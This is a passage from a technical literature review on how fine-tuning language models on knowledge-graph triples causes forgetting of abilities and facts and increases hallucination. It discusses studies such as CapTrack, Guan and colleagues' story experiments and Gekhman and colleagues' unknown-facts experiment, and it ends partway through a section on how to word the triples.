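An average over subjects can also hide a large loss in one of them. In *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on questions about Panasonic's technical documents, then tested it on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.26 points, from 72.13% to 70.87%, but accuracy on moral scenarios fell by 10.72 points. That subject has 895 of the 14,042 questions and accounts for more than half of the net loss. Bakhtiari and colleagues recommend reading the model's answers, because it may have kept its moral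 reasoning and changed its answer format. Scores on small subjects need more caution, since eight answers change the score by eight points in a subject with 100 questions.

### CapTrack

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure forgetting ability by ability. It defines forgetting as any systematic drift from the original model that harms its abilities, behaviour or reliability, and tests for it with 28 existing benchmarks in three groups. The first group covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in other languages. The second covers what it does by default, including how long its answers are and how often it refuses. The third covers how reliably it follows instructions, such as keeping to a required format or to commitments made earlier in a conversation.

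Some benchmarks were adapted to isolate one ability. Rephrased questions test whether knowledge survives a change of wording, and requests for the same answers in a strict data format test formatting. For 14 of the 52 metrics, another language model judges one narrow question at a time, such as whether a source supports a single claim. Changing the judge moved the results by about 1.1 percentage points on average, much less than the measured drift.

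Each result is a percentage change from the original model's score. A fall of more than 20% counts as catastrophic. Using percentage changes puts very different tests on one scale, but it makes strong models look more stable, as Thede and colleagues acknowledge. A five-point drop is a 6% loss for a model that scored 80 and a 12.5% loss for one that scored 40.

One study compared two ways of training seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. Instruction fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as triple training. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to prefer the better of two answers while keeping the original model as a reference. Under matched conditions, instruction fine-tuning reduced scores by an average of 12.7%, and preference optimisation by 2.7%. Applying preference optimisation after instruction fine-tuning reversed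 part of the drop.

General-knowledge tests missed much of the damage. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was slightly better on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on an instruction-following test, but 16.4% worse on multilingual tasks. Averaging all the benchmarks also hid losses. Model size made no consistent difference, and training on general instructions caused about as much forgetting as training on legal ones. Adapters and merging with the original model reduced the forgetting, but also reduced how much the model learned about law.

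The changes in default style are the most worrying for anyone building a story generator. Instruction fine-tuning on legal data cut CapTrack's verbosity score by 39.3% for Gemma and 35.8% for Llama, but by only 3.4% for Qwen. Response lengths also became more uniform. Thede and colleagues note that such drift isn't always harmful, and shorter answers may well suit a legal assistant. But terseness harms a story generator even if its factual scores stay the same.

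CapTrack's training data contained instructions and no triples, and most of its tests require a model that can follow instructions, which a plain T5 cannot. Its three-way division still applies to a T5 trained on triples, which could have separate tests for its knowledge, for the length and variety of the stories it writes unprompted, and for whether it keeps characters and events consistent.

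## What triple training did to downstream tasks and generated text

Three main experiments, all from 2020 and 2021, compare a model trained first on commonsense facts with a copy fine-tuned directly on the downstream task. Sentence classifiers lost up to ten points, short written explanations hardly changed, and five-sentence stories improved. It is hard to tell why the results disagree, because the experiments also differ in model, graph and metric, and none of them used T5 or BART.

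### Losses in sentence classification

Cui and Chen (2021) report the largest losses, in *Enhancing Natural Language Representation with Large-Scale Out-of-Domain Commonsense*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the enlarged version of ATOMIC, with its facts written as short sentences such as "PersonX promises PersonY. As a result, PersonX wants to fulfill his promise." The training was light, with a single pass over the data and a learning rate of 0.00001. They then fine-tuned each model for ten passes on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English-understanding tests, and compared it with the original model after the same fine-tuning.

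| Test | Task | Training examples | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,490 | 71.43 → 62.09 | 84.11 → 74.01 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 86.27 → 83.58 | 90.44 → 87.01 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 5,749 | 89.35 → 87.41 | 91.83 → 89.57 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 8,551 | 59.50 → 54.70 | 66.57 → 61.74 |
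| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 67,349 | 91.97 → 91.74 | 95.70 → 95.99 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 104,743 | 91.20 → 90.24 | 94.00 → 93.61 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for STS-B and CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

RTE has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and BERT lost more than two-fifths of its margin over guessing. But the test has only 277 questions, of which BERT got 26 fewer right and RoBERTa 28 fewer. If the before and after scores were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points for BERT and 3.4 for RoBERTa. Cui and Chen report one score per model, without repeating the runs with other random seeds, so an unlucky run could account for part of either drop. It is much less likely to account for both, or for the two models' nearly identical losses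 of 4.8 points on CoLA.

The losses are also smaller on tasks with more training data. On the four tests with fewer than 10,000 training examples, both models lost between 1.9 and 10.1 points. On SST-2 and QNLI, which have far more, neither model lost as much as one point. Fine-tuning may therefore repair most of the damage when a task has enough data. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative, as in SST-2, may not depend on anything that training on ATOMIC disrupts. Cui and Chen didn't test between these explanations by fine-tuning on smaller samples of the large datasets.

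The added facts should have helped on WSC273, a set of 273 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Jim comforted Kevin because he was upset". The answer often depends on people's feelings and motives, which ATOMIC records. BERT's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.0% and RoBERTa's from 90.1% to 87.9%. These drops are nine and six sentences, small enough to be noise, but neither model improved.

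Cui and Chen argued for a rival method that gives the model relevant facts as extra input, so the losses supported their position. They also didn't train on ordinary text for comparison, so any further training might have caused the same losses. The T5 experiments by Zhou and colleagues make that unlikely, since extra text infilling barely changed the model's scores while infilling on ATOMIC triples lowered them on all six commonsense tests. But BERT and RoBERTa are encoder-only models, so their results can't show what happens to generated text.

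### Explanations and story endings

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Language Generation with Multi-Hop Reasoning on Commonsense Knowledge Graph*, tested the small version of GPT-2 on three writing tasks. They fine-tuned one copy directly and trained another on Open Mind Common Sense before fine-tuning it. Open Mind Common Sense is the collection of sentences from which ConceptNet grew, so this extra training used commonsense facts written as sentences, not bare triples.

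In the first task, the model has to explain why a statement such as "Coke is made of alcohol" makes no sense. In the second, it reads two events and writes what probably happened between them, which researchers call abductive writing. The results for these two tasks were:

| Metric | Explanations, direct → commonsense first | Abductive writing, direct → commonsense first |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 15.63 → 15.55 | 9.80 → 9.62 |
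| METEOR | 38.76 → 38.28 | 25.82 → 25.83 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.32 → 37.53 | 32.90 → 32.88 |
| CIDEr | 77.09 → 75.60 | 57.52 → 57.50 |

The scores are too close to support Ji and colleagues' conclusion that the extra training degraded performance on both tasks. Two of the eight scores rose, and three of the six drops were smaller than 0.1. The largest drop, in CIDEr on explanations, is about 2%. The paper reports no variance, so it is unclear whether a second run would reverse the differences.

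Choices unrelated to triples can change these metrics much more. On CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence from a few given words, T5-base scored 16.40 on BLEU-4 on the public leaderboard and 24.90 in *Pre-training Text-to-Text Transformers for Concept-centric Common Sense*, which used different fine-tuning settings. Ji and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning their settings separately for each task, but a gap of 0.18 between two models still means very little.

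The third task was to write the last sentence of a five-sentence ROCStories story. The copy trained on commonsense sentences wrote more varied endings than the directly fine-tuned GPT-2. Distinct-2 rose from 0.304 to 0.352 and distinct-3 from 0.505 to 0.589, while BLEU-1 stayed at 25.5 and BLEU-2 went from 10.2 to 10.4. Ji and colleagues suspect that the extra training helped the model bring in concepts related to the story. For a story about a cheap bike that doesn't fit its owner, the directly fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote "So I decided to buy a new bike", and the other copy had the owner go to a bike shop.

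More specific sentences were not always more sensible. When asked what is wrong with "Coke is made of alcohol", the directly fine-tuned model wrote "Coke is a drink", which is true but explains nothing. The model with commonsense training wrote "Coke is not a liquid", which is false. When asked how a dog came to shred its new stuffed animal, both models wrote "Nancy found a toy that looked like a toy".

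The human judgements in this experiment are indirect. For each task, three people compared 100 outputs from each GPT-2 copy with those of a third model, which reasons over the graph while it writes. The third model serves as a common yardstick:

| Task | Reasonableness: wins / losses against direct copy | Reasonableness: wins / losses against commonsense-first copy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 54% / 21% | 58% / 18% |
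| Abductive writing | 56% / 20% | 50% / 20% |
| Story endings | 45% / 19% | 40% / 15% |

By this measure, commonsense training made GPT-2 slightly worse at explanations and slightly better at abductive writing, and left its story endings about as good as before. With 100 comparisons, all of these shifts could be due to chance. On fluency, the graph-based model won less often against the commonsense-first copy in all three tasks (18% against 24% for explanations, 12% against 15% for abductive writing, and 17% against 21% for story endings). These differences are also small, but they don't suggest that training on short factual sentences damaged GPT-2's grammar.

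### Whole stories

Guan and colleagues offer the best evidence that triple training can improve writing. Their system adds training on triples and a side task of distinguishing real stories from scrambled ones, and they also trained versions without one or both. Their published scores therefore allow a comparison of models trained with and without triples, both when the side task was included and when it wasn't.

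| Measure | No side task, without → with triples | Side task, without → with triples | Human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.96 → 8.04 | 7.70 → 7.85 | – |
| BLEU-2 | 0.141 → 0.140 | 0.136 → 0.143 | – |
| Triple coverage | 12.40 → 17.19 | 13.95 → 18.48 | 19.28 |
| Repetition-4 | 29.41% → 24.40% | 25.08% → 21.93% | 7.64% |
| Distinct-4 | 73.85% → 79.43% | 73.24% → 78.96% | 89.51% |

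Coverage, repetition and variety all improved by similar amounts in both comparisons. This agreement makes the gains more credible, although the paper did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. Coverage came close to that of human stories, but repetition remained about three times as high.

Perplexity got slightly worse both times, by 1% and 2%. It is the only measure in the table of how well the model predicts human-written text, so it is the most likely to reflect forgetting. The increase could equally be noise, but if it is real, triple training made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary stories, and fine-tuning on 88,344 of them did not fully reverse that.

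Two ranking tests, however, showed small gains. In the test with swapped sentences, the finished model ranked the true story first 72.7% of the time, against 71.5% for the model trained without triples. In the test with wrong opening sentences, the figures were 76.2% and 74.9%. Each test used 1,000 stories, so the gains come to 12 and 13 stories. The safest reading of all three measures is that the model's general ability with stories barely changed.

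Crowdworkers preferred the stories from the triple-trained model. On logic, it won 48% of 200 comparisons with the model without triples, lost 29% and tied 23%. On grammar, it won 46%, lost 23% and tied 21%. The grammar figures add up to only 90%, so at least one must be a misprint, though correcting it would not erase the lead. Guan and colleagues report both results as significant at the 1% level, though the judges agreed with each other only modestly.

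One example starts with a man driving in the snow. The model trained on triples has his car break down and a tow truck take him home. The model without that training has him stop for a young lady, check his ID, find it lost and realise that he has forgotten it. The first story is better, and it sticks to things that plausibly go with cars and snow. The researchers chose this example, but it fits the pattern in the scores.

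The experiment had no text run, though, so a million sentences of simple fiction might have reduced repetition just as well.

### The thin evidence on T5 and BART

Almost nobody has measured how triple training affects the text that encoder-decoder models generate. The survey *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* describes three story systems that fine-tune a pretrained model on text made from triples. Two use GPT-2, and only one, CoEP, uses BART, an encoder-decoder model.

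In *What Makes the Story Forward?*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2022) argue that models fine-tuned first on knowledge graphs and then on stories usually suffer "serious knowledge forgetting", meaning that they lose the injected facts during the second stage. Their system, CoEP, therefore uses two copies of BART. One learns from ATOMIC to infer what the characters want and feel, and its decoder stays frozen while the system learns to write stories. The other trains on 39,530 pairs of consecutive events from ConceptNet, averaging 2.67 words per event, and then learns to write the next event in a story.

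The diagnosis is plausible but probably too strong as a general rule. Guan and colleagues' finished story model still distinguished correct relations from incorrect ones much better than a model without triple training, so it kept at least some of the knowledge.

*Injecting Domain Knowledge in Language Models for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) includes a more direct comparison. The researchers fine-tuned the large version of BART on the facts in a series of knowledge bases, then on the downstream task. They then tested how often it picked the right reply in a dialogue. Compared with plain BART, accuracy rose on two of the five parts of the test (70.8% to 71.5%, and 71.3% to 72.7%) and fell on three (72.5% to 72.1%, 76.5% to 75.6%, and 78.9% to 74.4%). The average fell from 74.0% to 73.3%. Only the fall of 4.5 points stands out, and the test didn't measure how well the model writes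 replies.

For T5, the closest thing to a writing test is the CommonGen experiment in *Pre-training Text-to-Text Transformers for Concept-centric Common Sense*. The researchers trained T5-base on 500,000 Wikipedia sentences with three tasks: rebuilding a sentence from its shuffled nouns and verbs, restoring a sentence in which some words had been swapped, and picking the real sentence over a distorted one. The resulting model, CALM, scored 26.40 on BLEU-4, compared with 24.90 for T5 and 25.10 for T5 after the same number of extra steps of ordinary infilling.

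Given the words grass, dog, ball and chase, T5 wrote "a dog is chased by a ball on the grass", and CALM wrote "dog chasing a ball in the grass". CALM correctly had the dog chase the ball but left out the article before "dog", and it dropped articles in most of the eight sample sentences. Even successful commonsense training can change a model's style, and BLEU doesn't measure whether readers would mind the change.

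CALM was not trained on triples, so this result is not direct evidence about the harm triples do. It does show that training T5 for common sense can leave its writing intact when the model has to produce whole sentences. Summarisation after triple training seems to be untested, even though its long inputs make it a good task for detecting damage.

### Why the results disagree

Training on full sentences instead of raw triples may help, but it can't be enough to prevent losses. GPT-2 was trained on full sentences in both writing experiments and showed little harm, while Zhou and colleagues' T5 filled gaps in raw triples and got worse. However, Cui and Chen's models were also trained on facts in sentence form, and they had the largest losses of all.

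Another possible explanation is how closely the downstream task resembles the triples. Cui and Chen favour this view, citing a 2020 study by Gururangan and colleagues in which continued pretraining needed data from a domain similar to the task's. Stories about everyday life already resemble the triples in ATOMIC and ConceptNet, and Guan and colleagues brought them closer still. They replaced every name in ROCStories with a placeholder for a male, female or unknown person, and replaced PersonX and PersonY in ATOMIC with the same male and female placeholders.

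A task's similarity to ATOMIC doesn't explain every result. Commonsense questions and pronoun puzzles also concern everyday life, but models did no better on them after training on ATOMIC. Scores on SST-2 hardly changed, even though its film reviews have little in common with ATOMIC.

The size of the fine-tuning set explains more. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned on 88,344 stories. Ji and colleagues used 90,000 examples for story endings, 50,481 for abductive writing and 25,596 for explanations. The small GLUE tasks, where the serious losses occurred, have between 2,490 and 8,551 training examples. Across the two writing experiments and GLUE, no task with more than 50,000 examples shows a clear loss, and the explanation task shows at most a slight one.

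The studies behind this pattern also differ in other ways. For example, GPT-2 kept the same next-token objective from pretraining to story writing, while BERT and RoBERTa switched from filling gaps to classifying sentences. Repeating Guan and colleagues' comparison with 900 stories instead of 88,344 would be an easy way to test the idea. Until someone does, results with a small story dataset will probably be closer to Cui and Chen's than to Guan and colleagues'.

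A large fine-tuning set may restore general skills without preserving facts. In the BERT experiments by Wallat and colleagues, every model fine-tuned for a task held less factual knowledge than the original, and a larger question-answering dataset did not reduce the loss. The loss was smaller when the downstream task depended on knowledge, in this case ranking texts by how well they match a query. A story task that rarely needs a given fact would do little to preserve it.

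Accuracy falls when a classifier loses an ability, but distinct-4 and triple coverage can both rise while a model gets worse at keeping a plot coherent. If the only gains were on these two metrics, one could dismiss them.

The human judgements in Guan and colleagues' study are harder to dismiss. Judges found the stories more logical and more grammatical, though the stories were short. Nobody has given a triple-trained model both a test like RTE and a story-writing task, so the same training might improve short stories while damaging other abilities.

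### Facts that a model knows but does not use

Ji and colleagues explain their flat scores differently, arguing that learning to reproduce triples hardly teaches a model to use them in tasks that require reasoning. A model might learn that snow, cars and accidents belong together, which is enough to make a story more varied, without learning to reason from one fact to the next. That would account for gains in variety without gains in explanation. Moiseev and colleagues found something similar with T5, whose accuracy rose steeply on questions that needed one injected triple but hardly at all on questions that needed two.

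Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, measured this gap in more recent models. They turned each triple from a biomedical graph and an academic one into a question. For example, one question asks which gene or protein is found in embryos (IGFBP3), and another asks which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). After fine-tuning on both, the model is asked a question it hasn't seen, which drug targets the genes or proteins found in embryos.

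The experiments covered six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and used 1,000 facts at a time. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at most 6% of the single-fact questions correctly, so the facts were new to them. Afterwards they answered 97% to 100% of those questions correctly, but only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions.

Larger models did only slightly better on the biomedical graph and no better overall on the academic one. Two-step accuracy stayed at or below 18% as the number of injected facts varied from 100 to 10,000. The models scored much higher, 77% to 98%, when they had to find an answer that two facts shared, such as the protein that carries two given drugs. Dai and colleagues point out that the right answer to these questions is often one the model has already learned to give.

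Models trained on only the facts for a single question, with all weights updated, could recall those facts after two or three passes. After 30 passes, the smaller Qwen models could answer the two-step question about 60% of the time and the smaller Llama models about 30%. When they succeeded, they needed roughly two to six more passes than they had taken to memorise the facts. Stopping training as soon as the model can recite its triples may therefore be too early, though longer training brings more risk of forgetting.

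Dai and colleagues tested whether the model failed two-step questions because it hadn't stored the facts or because it couldn't access them. While the model worked on a question, they copied its internal representation of the starting entity from one layer into another, which adds no new information. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 11% to 54%. This is an upper limit, because they tried every pair of layers and counted a question as answered if any pair worked. Copying in the representation of an unrelated entity raised accuracy only to 18%, so most of the gain came from the stored fact.

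Copying from early or late layers into the middle ones was the most useful. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores facts in places that the middle layers, which do the reasoning, don't reach. Once the model can recite the facts, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move the knowledge to where it would be useful.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning recovered part of the gap, and more of it in larger models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 12% to 39%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter one only from 8% to 13%. The gap may matter less in stories, because a story can state each step, such as a slick road causing a skid and the skid causing a broken arm, so the model seldom has to make two steps at once without writing out the first. This is a guess, because Dai and colleagues tested short answers about genes and research papers, not stories.

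The paper also tests a fix during training, an added loss that pulls the middle layer's representation of an entity towards its representation in a later layer. Accuracy on the two-step questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models (8.5% to 16.6%, and 9.6% to 18.7%) and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, but the models still failed more than four out of five of these questions. Recall of the single facts stayed at about 98%.

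Training directly on two-step questions can bring back the forgetting that the rest of the procedure tries to avoid. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), updating all of a model's weights on both one-step and two-step questions about one group of entities brought accuracy on that group to 99–100%. Accuracy on one-step questions about a second group, which the researchers had left out of this training, was 1%.

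## Factual errors after training on unknown facts

Measures of fluency or variety would not detect a loss of facts like the one in the last experiment, because a fine-tuned model can write good sentences and still get things wrong that it used to get right. Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations. Most of the evidence that new facts cause them comes from question answering with decoder-only models, and in several of the experiments the new facts came from knowledge-graph triples.

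### What happens as a model learns unknown facts

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used Wikidata triples rewritten as questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", and first checked which ones Google's PaLM 2-S model could already answer. They asked each question with ten prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, then used these answers to sort the facts into four groups.

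| Group | Answers from the original model | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right under every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right under some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, some samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the results on separate questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. A straight line describes the pattern well:

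accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown facts learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If unknown facts make up half the set, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the run with half known and half unknown facts, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes through the training set.

These averages understate the damage, because the test set includes questions the model could never answer. After training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. After 50 passes on highly known facts alone, it was 98.4%. The harm also extended to seven relations absent from the training data, though it was less than half as large there.

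Stopping training when accuracy peaks avoids most of the loss, and so does removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose to 61.8% and stayed there, but at the peak the model answered only 59% of all questions. It was right on about 36% of the full set, compared with 43% after ordinary training. The method is also of little use for story generation, where "I don't know" is rarely a useful output.

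### How many facts fit into a small adapter

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used templates to turn triples from DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, into 21,036 question-answer pairs. The model was therefore not trained on bare triples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not answer 14,373 of the questions under any prompt. The researchers trained it on between 1 and 3,000 of these unknown facts for ten passes, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

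They also ran two general tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA questions are about common misconceptions. In the version shown here, the model picks the one true answer from four or five options, so a model that guessed at random would score 20% to 25%.

| New facts | Share learned | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 38.2% | 67.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 35.9% | 68.2% |
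| 10 | 100% | 30.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| 100 | 98% | 30.4% | 66.3% |
| 500 | 100% | 29.0% | 64.9% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 29.4% | 57.9% |

The adapter had enough capacity to store the facts, but scores on general benchmarks fell. Most of the drop on TruthfulQA came with the first ten facts, and the next 2,990 lowered the score by only about one more point. The MMLU score fell at ten facts, recovered, and fell again at 3,000. The drop at ten facts seems to have happened because the model kept giving the same few answers. It answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times, while the original model gave its most common answer 661 times.

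The original model also refused to answer 3,189 of the questions, about 15%. After training on one new fact it refused 758, and after training on ten it refused none.

Pletenev and colleagues tried to limit the damage by adding either known facts or rewordings of the new questions to the training data. With 3,000 new facts, the results were:

| Added for each new fact | Share learned | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
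|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 29.4% | 57.9% |
| 1 known fact | 92% | 25.7% | 62.3% |
| 10 known facts | 48% | 26.3% | 55.4% |
| 1 rewording | 97% | 31.9% | 60.5% |
| 10 rewordings | 99% | 30.5% | 44.1% |

On the DBpedia questions, adding one known fact per new fact gave the best balance of gains and losses. The model's grasp improved on 22.9% of the questions and worsened on 20.2%, compared with 22.2% and 23.5% without known facts. But the same mixture brought TruthfulQA close to chance. Rows with ten additions per fact involve eleven times as many examples over the same ten passes, so longer training may explain some of the harm there.

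On the version of TruthfulQA in which the model writes its own answer, ROUGE-L fell from 58.5 to 25.4 after training on 3,000 new facts. Part of that drop probably came from shorter replies rather than false ones, since the model was trained on answers of a few words and short replies overlap less with full-sentence references.

### Known facts against unknown facts

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned one copy of a model only on facts it knew and another on the same number of facts it didn't. They call the difference in accuracy between the two the factuality gap. They then asked whether a better prompt could close it, by putting a few solved examples of known facts in front of each question, sometimes with a line of reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B at the end of training, the scores were:

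| Training and test data | No examples: unknown / known | With examples: unknown / known |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata questions | 24.8 / 38.5 | 39.0 / 42.2 |
| PopQA, another set of fact questions | 27.0 / 35.6 | 37.9 / 38.7 |
| MMLU | 33.9 / 37.1 | 54.6 / 67.9 |
| Written biographies | 46.9 / 49.7 | 48.3 / 50.9 |

On the Wikidata questions the gap shrank from 13.7 points to 3.3, and on PopQA it nearly vanished. So the copy tuned on unknown facts still held much of the knowledge it had seemed to lose, but needed a better prompt to produce it. The result somewhat overstates the recovery, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported whichever worked best for that copy.

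On MMLU the examples widened the gap to 13 points. In the biographies, the experiment's only free writing, the gap was already small and the examples hardly changed it. The two copies tuned on Wikidata facts scored almost the same on MMLU (66.7% and 67.1%), so the harm is mostly limited to facts similar to those in the training data.

### Why new facts cause errors

One explanation is that the model learns to guess, because each unknown fact in the training data rewards a confident answer that the model's existing knowledge doesn't support. Gekhman and colleagues lean toward this explanation because training on unknown facts about places reduced accuracy on seemingly unrelated questions about founders. The disappearance of refusals in Llama is also consistent with it.

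Another explanation is interference between related facts, which Palit and colleagues analysed in their small model of factual memory. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether interference or a learned habit of guessing better explains the errors. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B invented places, each paired with a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (Bergamo plus Pasadena), and others had random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds of place were equally unknown to the model, so any habit of guessing should have grown equally in both runs. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million of them, accuracy on known facts kept out of training fell by 39 points for the name-like places and by at most 4 for the random labels.

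They also made two intermediate kinds of name. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss rose in step with how closely the original model's representations of the new names resembled those of real cities:

| Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|
| 0.45 (random labels) | 2.1 points |
| 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| 0.71 (name-like) | 10.3 points |

This is also evidence against the limited-capacity explanation that Wallat and colleagues gave for some of BERT's losses, since a million random labels should use as much of a network's capacity as a million names. Interference can also spread a new fact's wording. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes models applying a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. How much they do this depends on how probable the fact's key word was before training.

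I find interference the most convincing explanation for the lost facts, but it doesn't explain why training on one new fact removed three-quarters of Llama's refusals. A single fact overlaps with too little else to cause that, so a change in how readily the model answers seems more likely.

The remaining explanation is disturbed retrieval, in which the model still stores the facts but fails to retrieve them correctly. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned it on questions about invented people. When every question about one attribute, such as a person's university, concerned people absent from the earlier training, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. The model also attended less to the person's name when it began its answer.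 Including some known people in the questions about that attribute reduced the drop in accuracy.

Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the errors. But on real Wikidata questions, accuracy improved under this penalty while attention to the names fell further, so reduced attention to names can't be the whole cause of the errors.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found no such disturbance. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies, then on biographies of new people. The model's recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, but its attention patterns barely changed. The same collapse occurred in a simple network with no attention layers. They conclude that training on new facts corrupts those already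 stored in the feedforward layers.

A result from Kaplan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they trained only the feedforward layers, accuracy on the known facts kept out of training ended at 78.2%, almost the same as when they trained all the weights (78.0%). When they trained only the attention layers, accuracy stayed at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. The damage therefore probably starts in the feedforward layers. Because each layer feeds the next, the weaker attention that Dang and colleagues measured could be a later effect.

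One experiment could separate guessing, interference and failed retrieval as causes of these errors. It would train the same model on new facts about entities with either name-like or random names, using either the fact or "I don't know" as the answer. It would then test known facts with and without solved examples in the prompt. Errors from guessing should appear with both kinds of name and vanish when the training answer is "I don't know". Errors from interference should depend on the kind of name. Errors that shrink when the prompt contains examples point to failed retrieval, though interference could also damage retrieval without erasing the stored facts.

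Errors from training on unknown facts spread to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained on facts about unknown people, then measured how far accuracy fell on several rewritten versions of their reasoning questions. It fell by about 17 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by about 7 on questions with the same meaning in different words. This is a concern for triple training, which often uses one fixed template per relation and so gives thousands of facts nearly the same wording.

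### Sorting the triples before training

The practical step is to find out what the original model already knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues did this for longer texts with Qwen 3 4B in *Stick to What You Know* (2026). They split each training answer into single claims and asked the original model five questions about each claim, sampling two answers per question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a matching answer and at most two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

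They then trained three copies on the same prompts, varying only the share of known claims among the factual claims in the answers. Asked for biographies of 500 people, the copies produced:

| Known claims in training | Claims that were correct | Total correct claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training on half the amount of unknown claims did as much harm as training on the full amount. Much of the benefit of known claims came from the model making fewer claims, though, and the most accurate copy made the fewest correct claims. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, and a related model from the same study refused 30 of 541 test instructions, mostly requests for creative writing. The method would therefore suit a story generator better without the refusals.

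Triples are easier than prose to sort into known and unknown facts, because each one makes a single claim. With T5, a researcher can mask the tail, word the rest of the triple in several ways, and check whether the model restores the tail. Exact matching suits Wikidata, but ATOMIC has many acceptable tails for each event, so a person or a second model should judge the answers.

Checking every triple takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model 170 times per fact. At that rate, checking the 1.2 million sentences in Guan and colleagues' story experiment would take about 200 million runs. A sample of a few hundred triples per relation would be enough to find the relations whose facts are all unknown to the model. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that these relations are the most harmful.

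The partly known triples should stay in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues got their best overall accuracy, 43.6%, by training on "maybe known" facts, compared with 40.5% for highly known ones. The unknown triples are harder to decide on because they contain the new information. If T5 already has most of this commonsense knowledge, as Da and colleagues concluded, checking which triples it knows may show that triple training can add less than its designers hope, and also do less damage.

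After the sorting, the researcher can also keep a few hundred known triples out of training as a test set. Any later drop in the model's score on them directly measures this damage.

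## Wording the triples and choosing the training objective

After sorting the triples, a researcher must decide how to word them and which part of each the model should predict. These choices affect how closely the training data resemble pretraining text, and they take little effort compared with the training itself. In the main experiment on T5, one combination of wording and prediction target lowered the scores on all six tests, and another raised them on all six.

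### Four forms of one triple

In the ATOMIC-style triple (PersonX cooks a meal, xNeed, to buy ingredients), xNeed marks what the person has to do beforehand. There are four common ways to turn this triple into a training example for T5. The table shows T5's placeholder as a blank and omits it from the target.

| Form | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | PersonX cooks a meal xNeed ____ | to buy ingredients |
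| Template sentence | PersonX cooks a meal. Before that, PersonX needed ____. | to buy ingredients |
| Model-written sentence | Before cooking a meal, you usually have to ____ for it. | buy the ingredients |
| Ordinary sentence with an inferred fact | He plans to cook a meal for himself. xNeed ____ | to buy ingredients |

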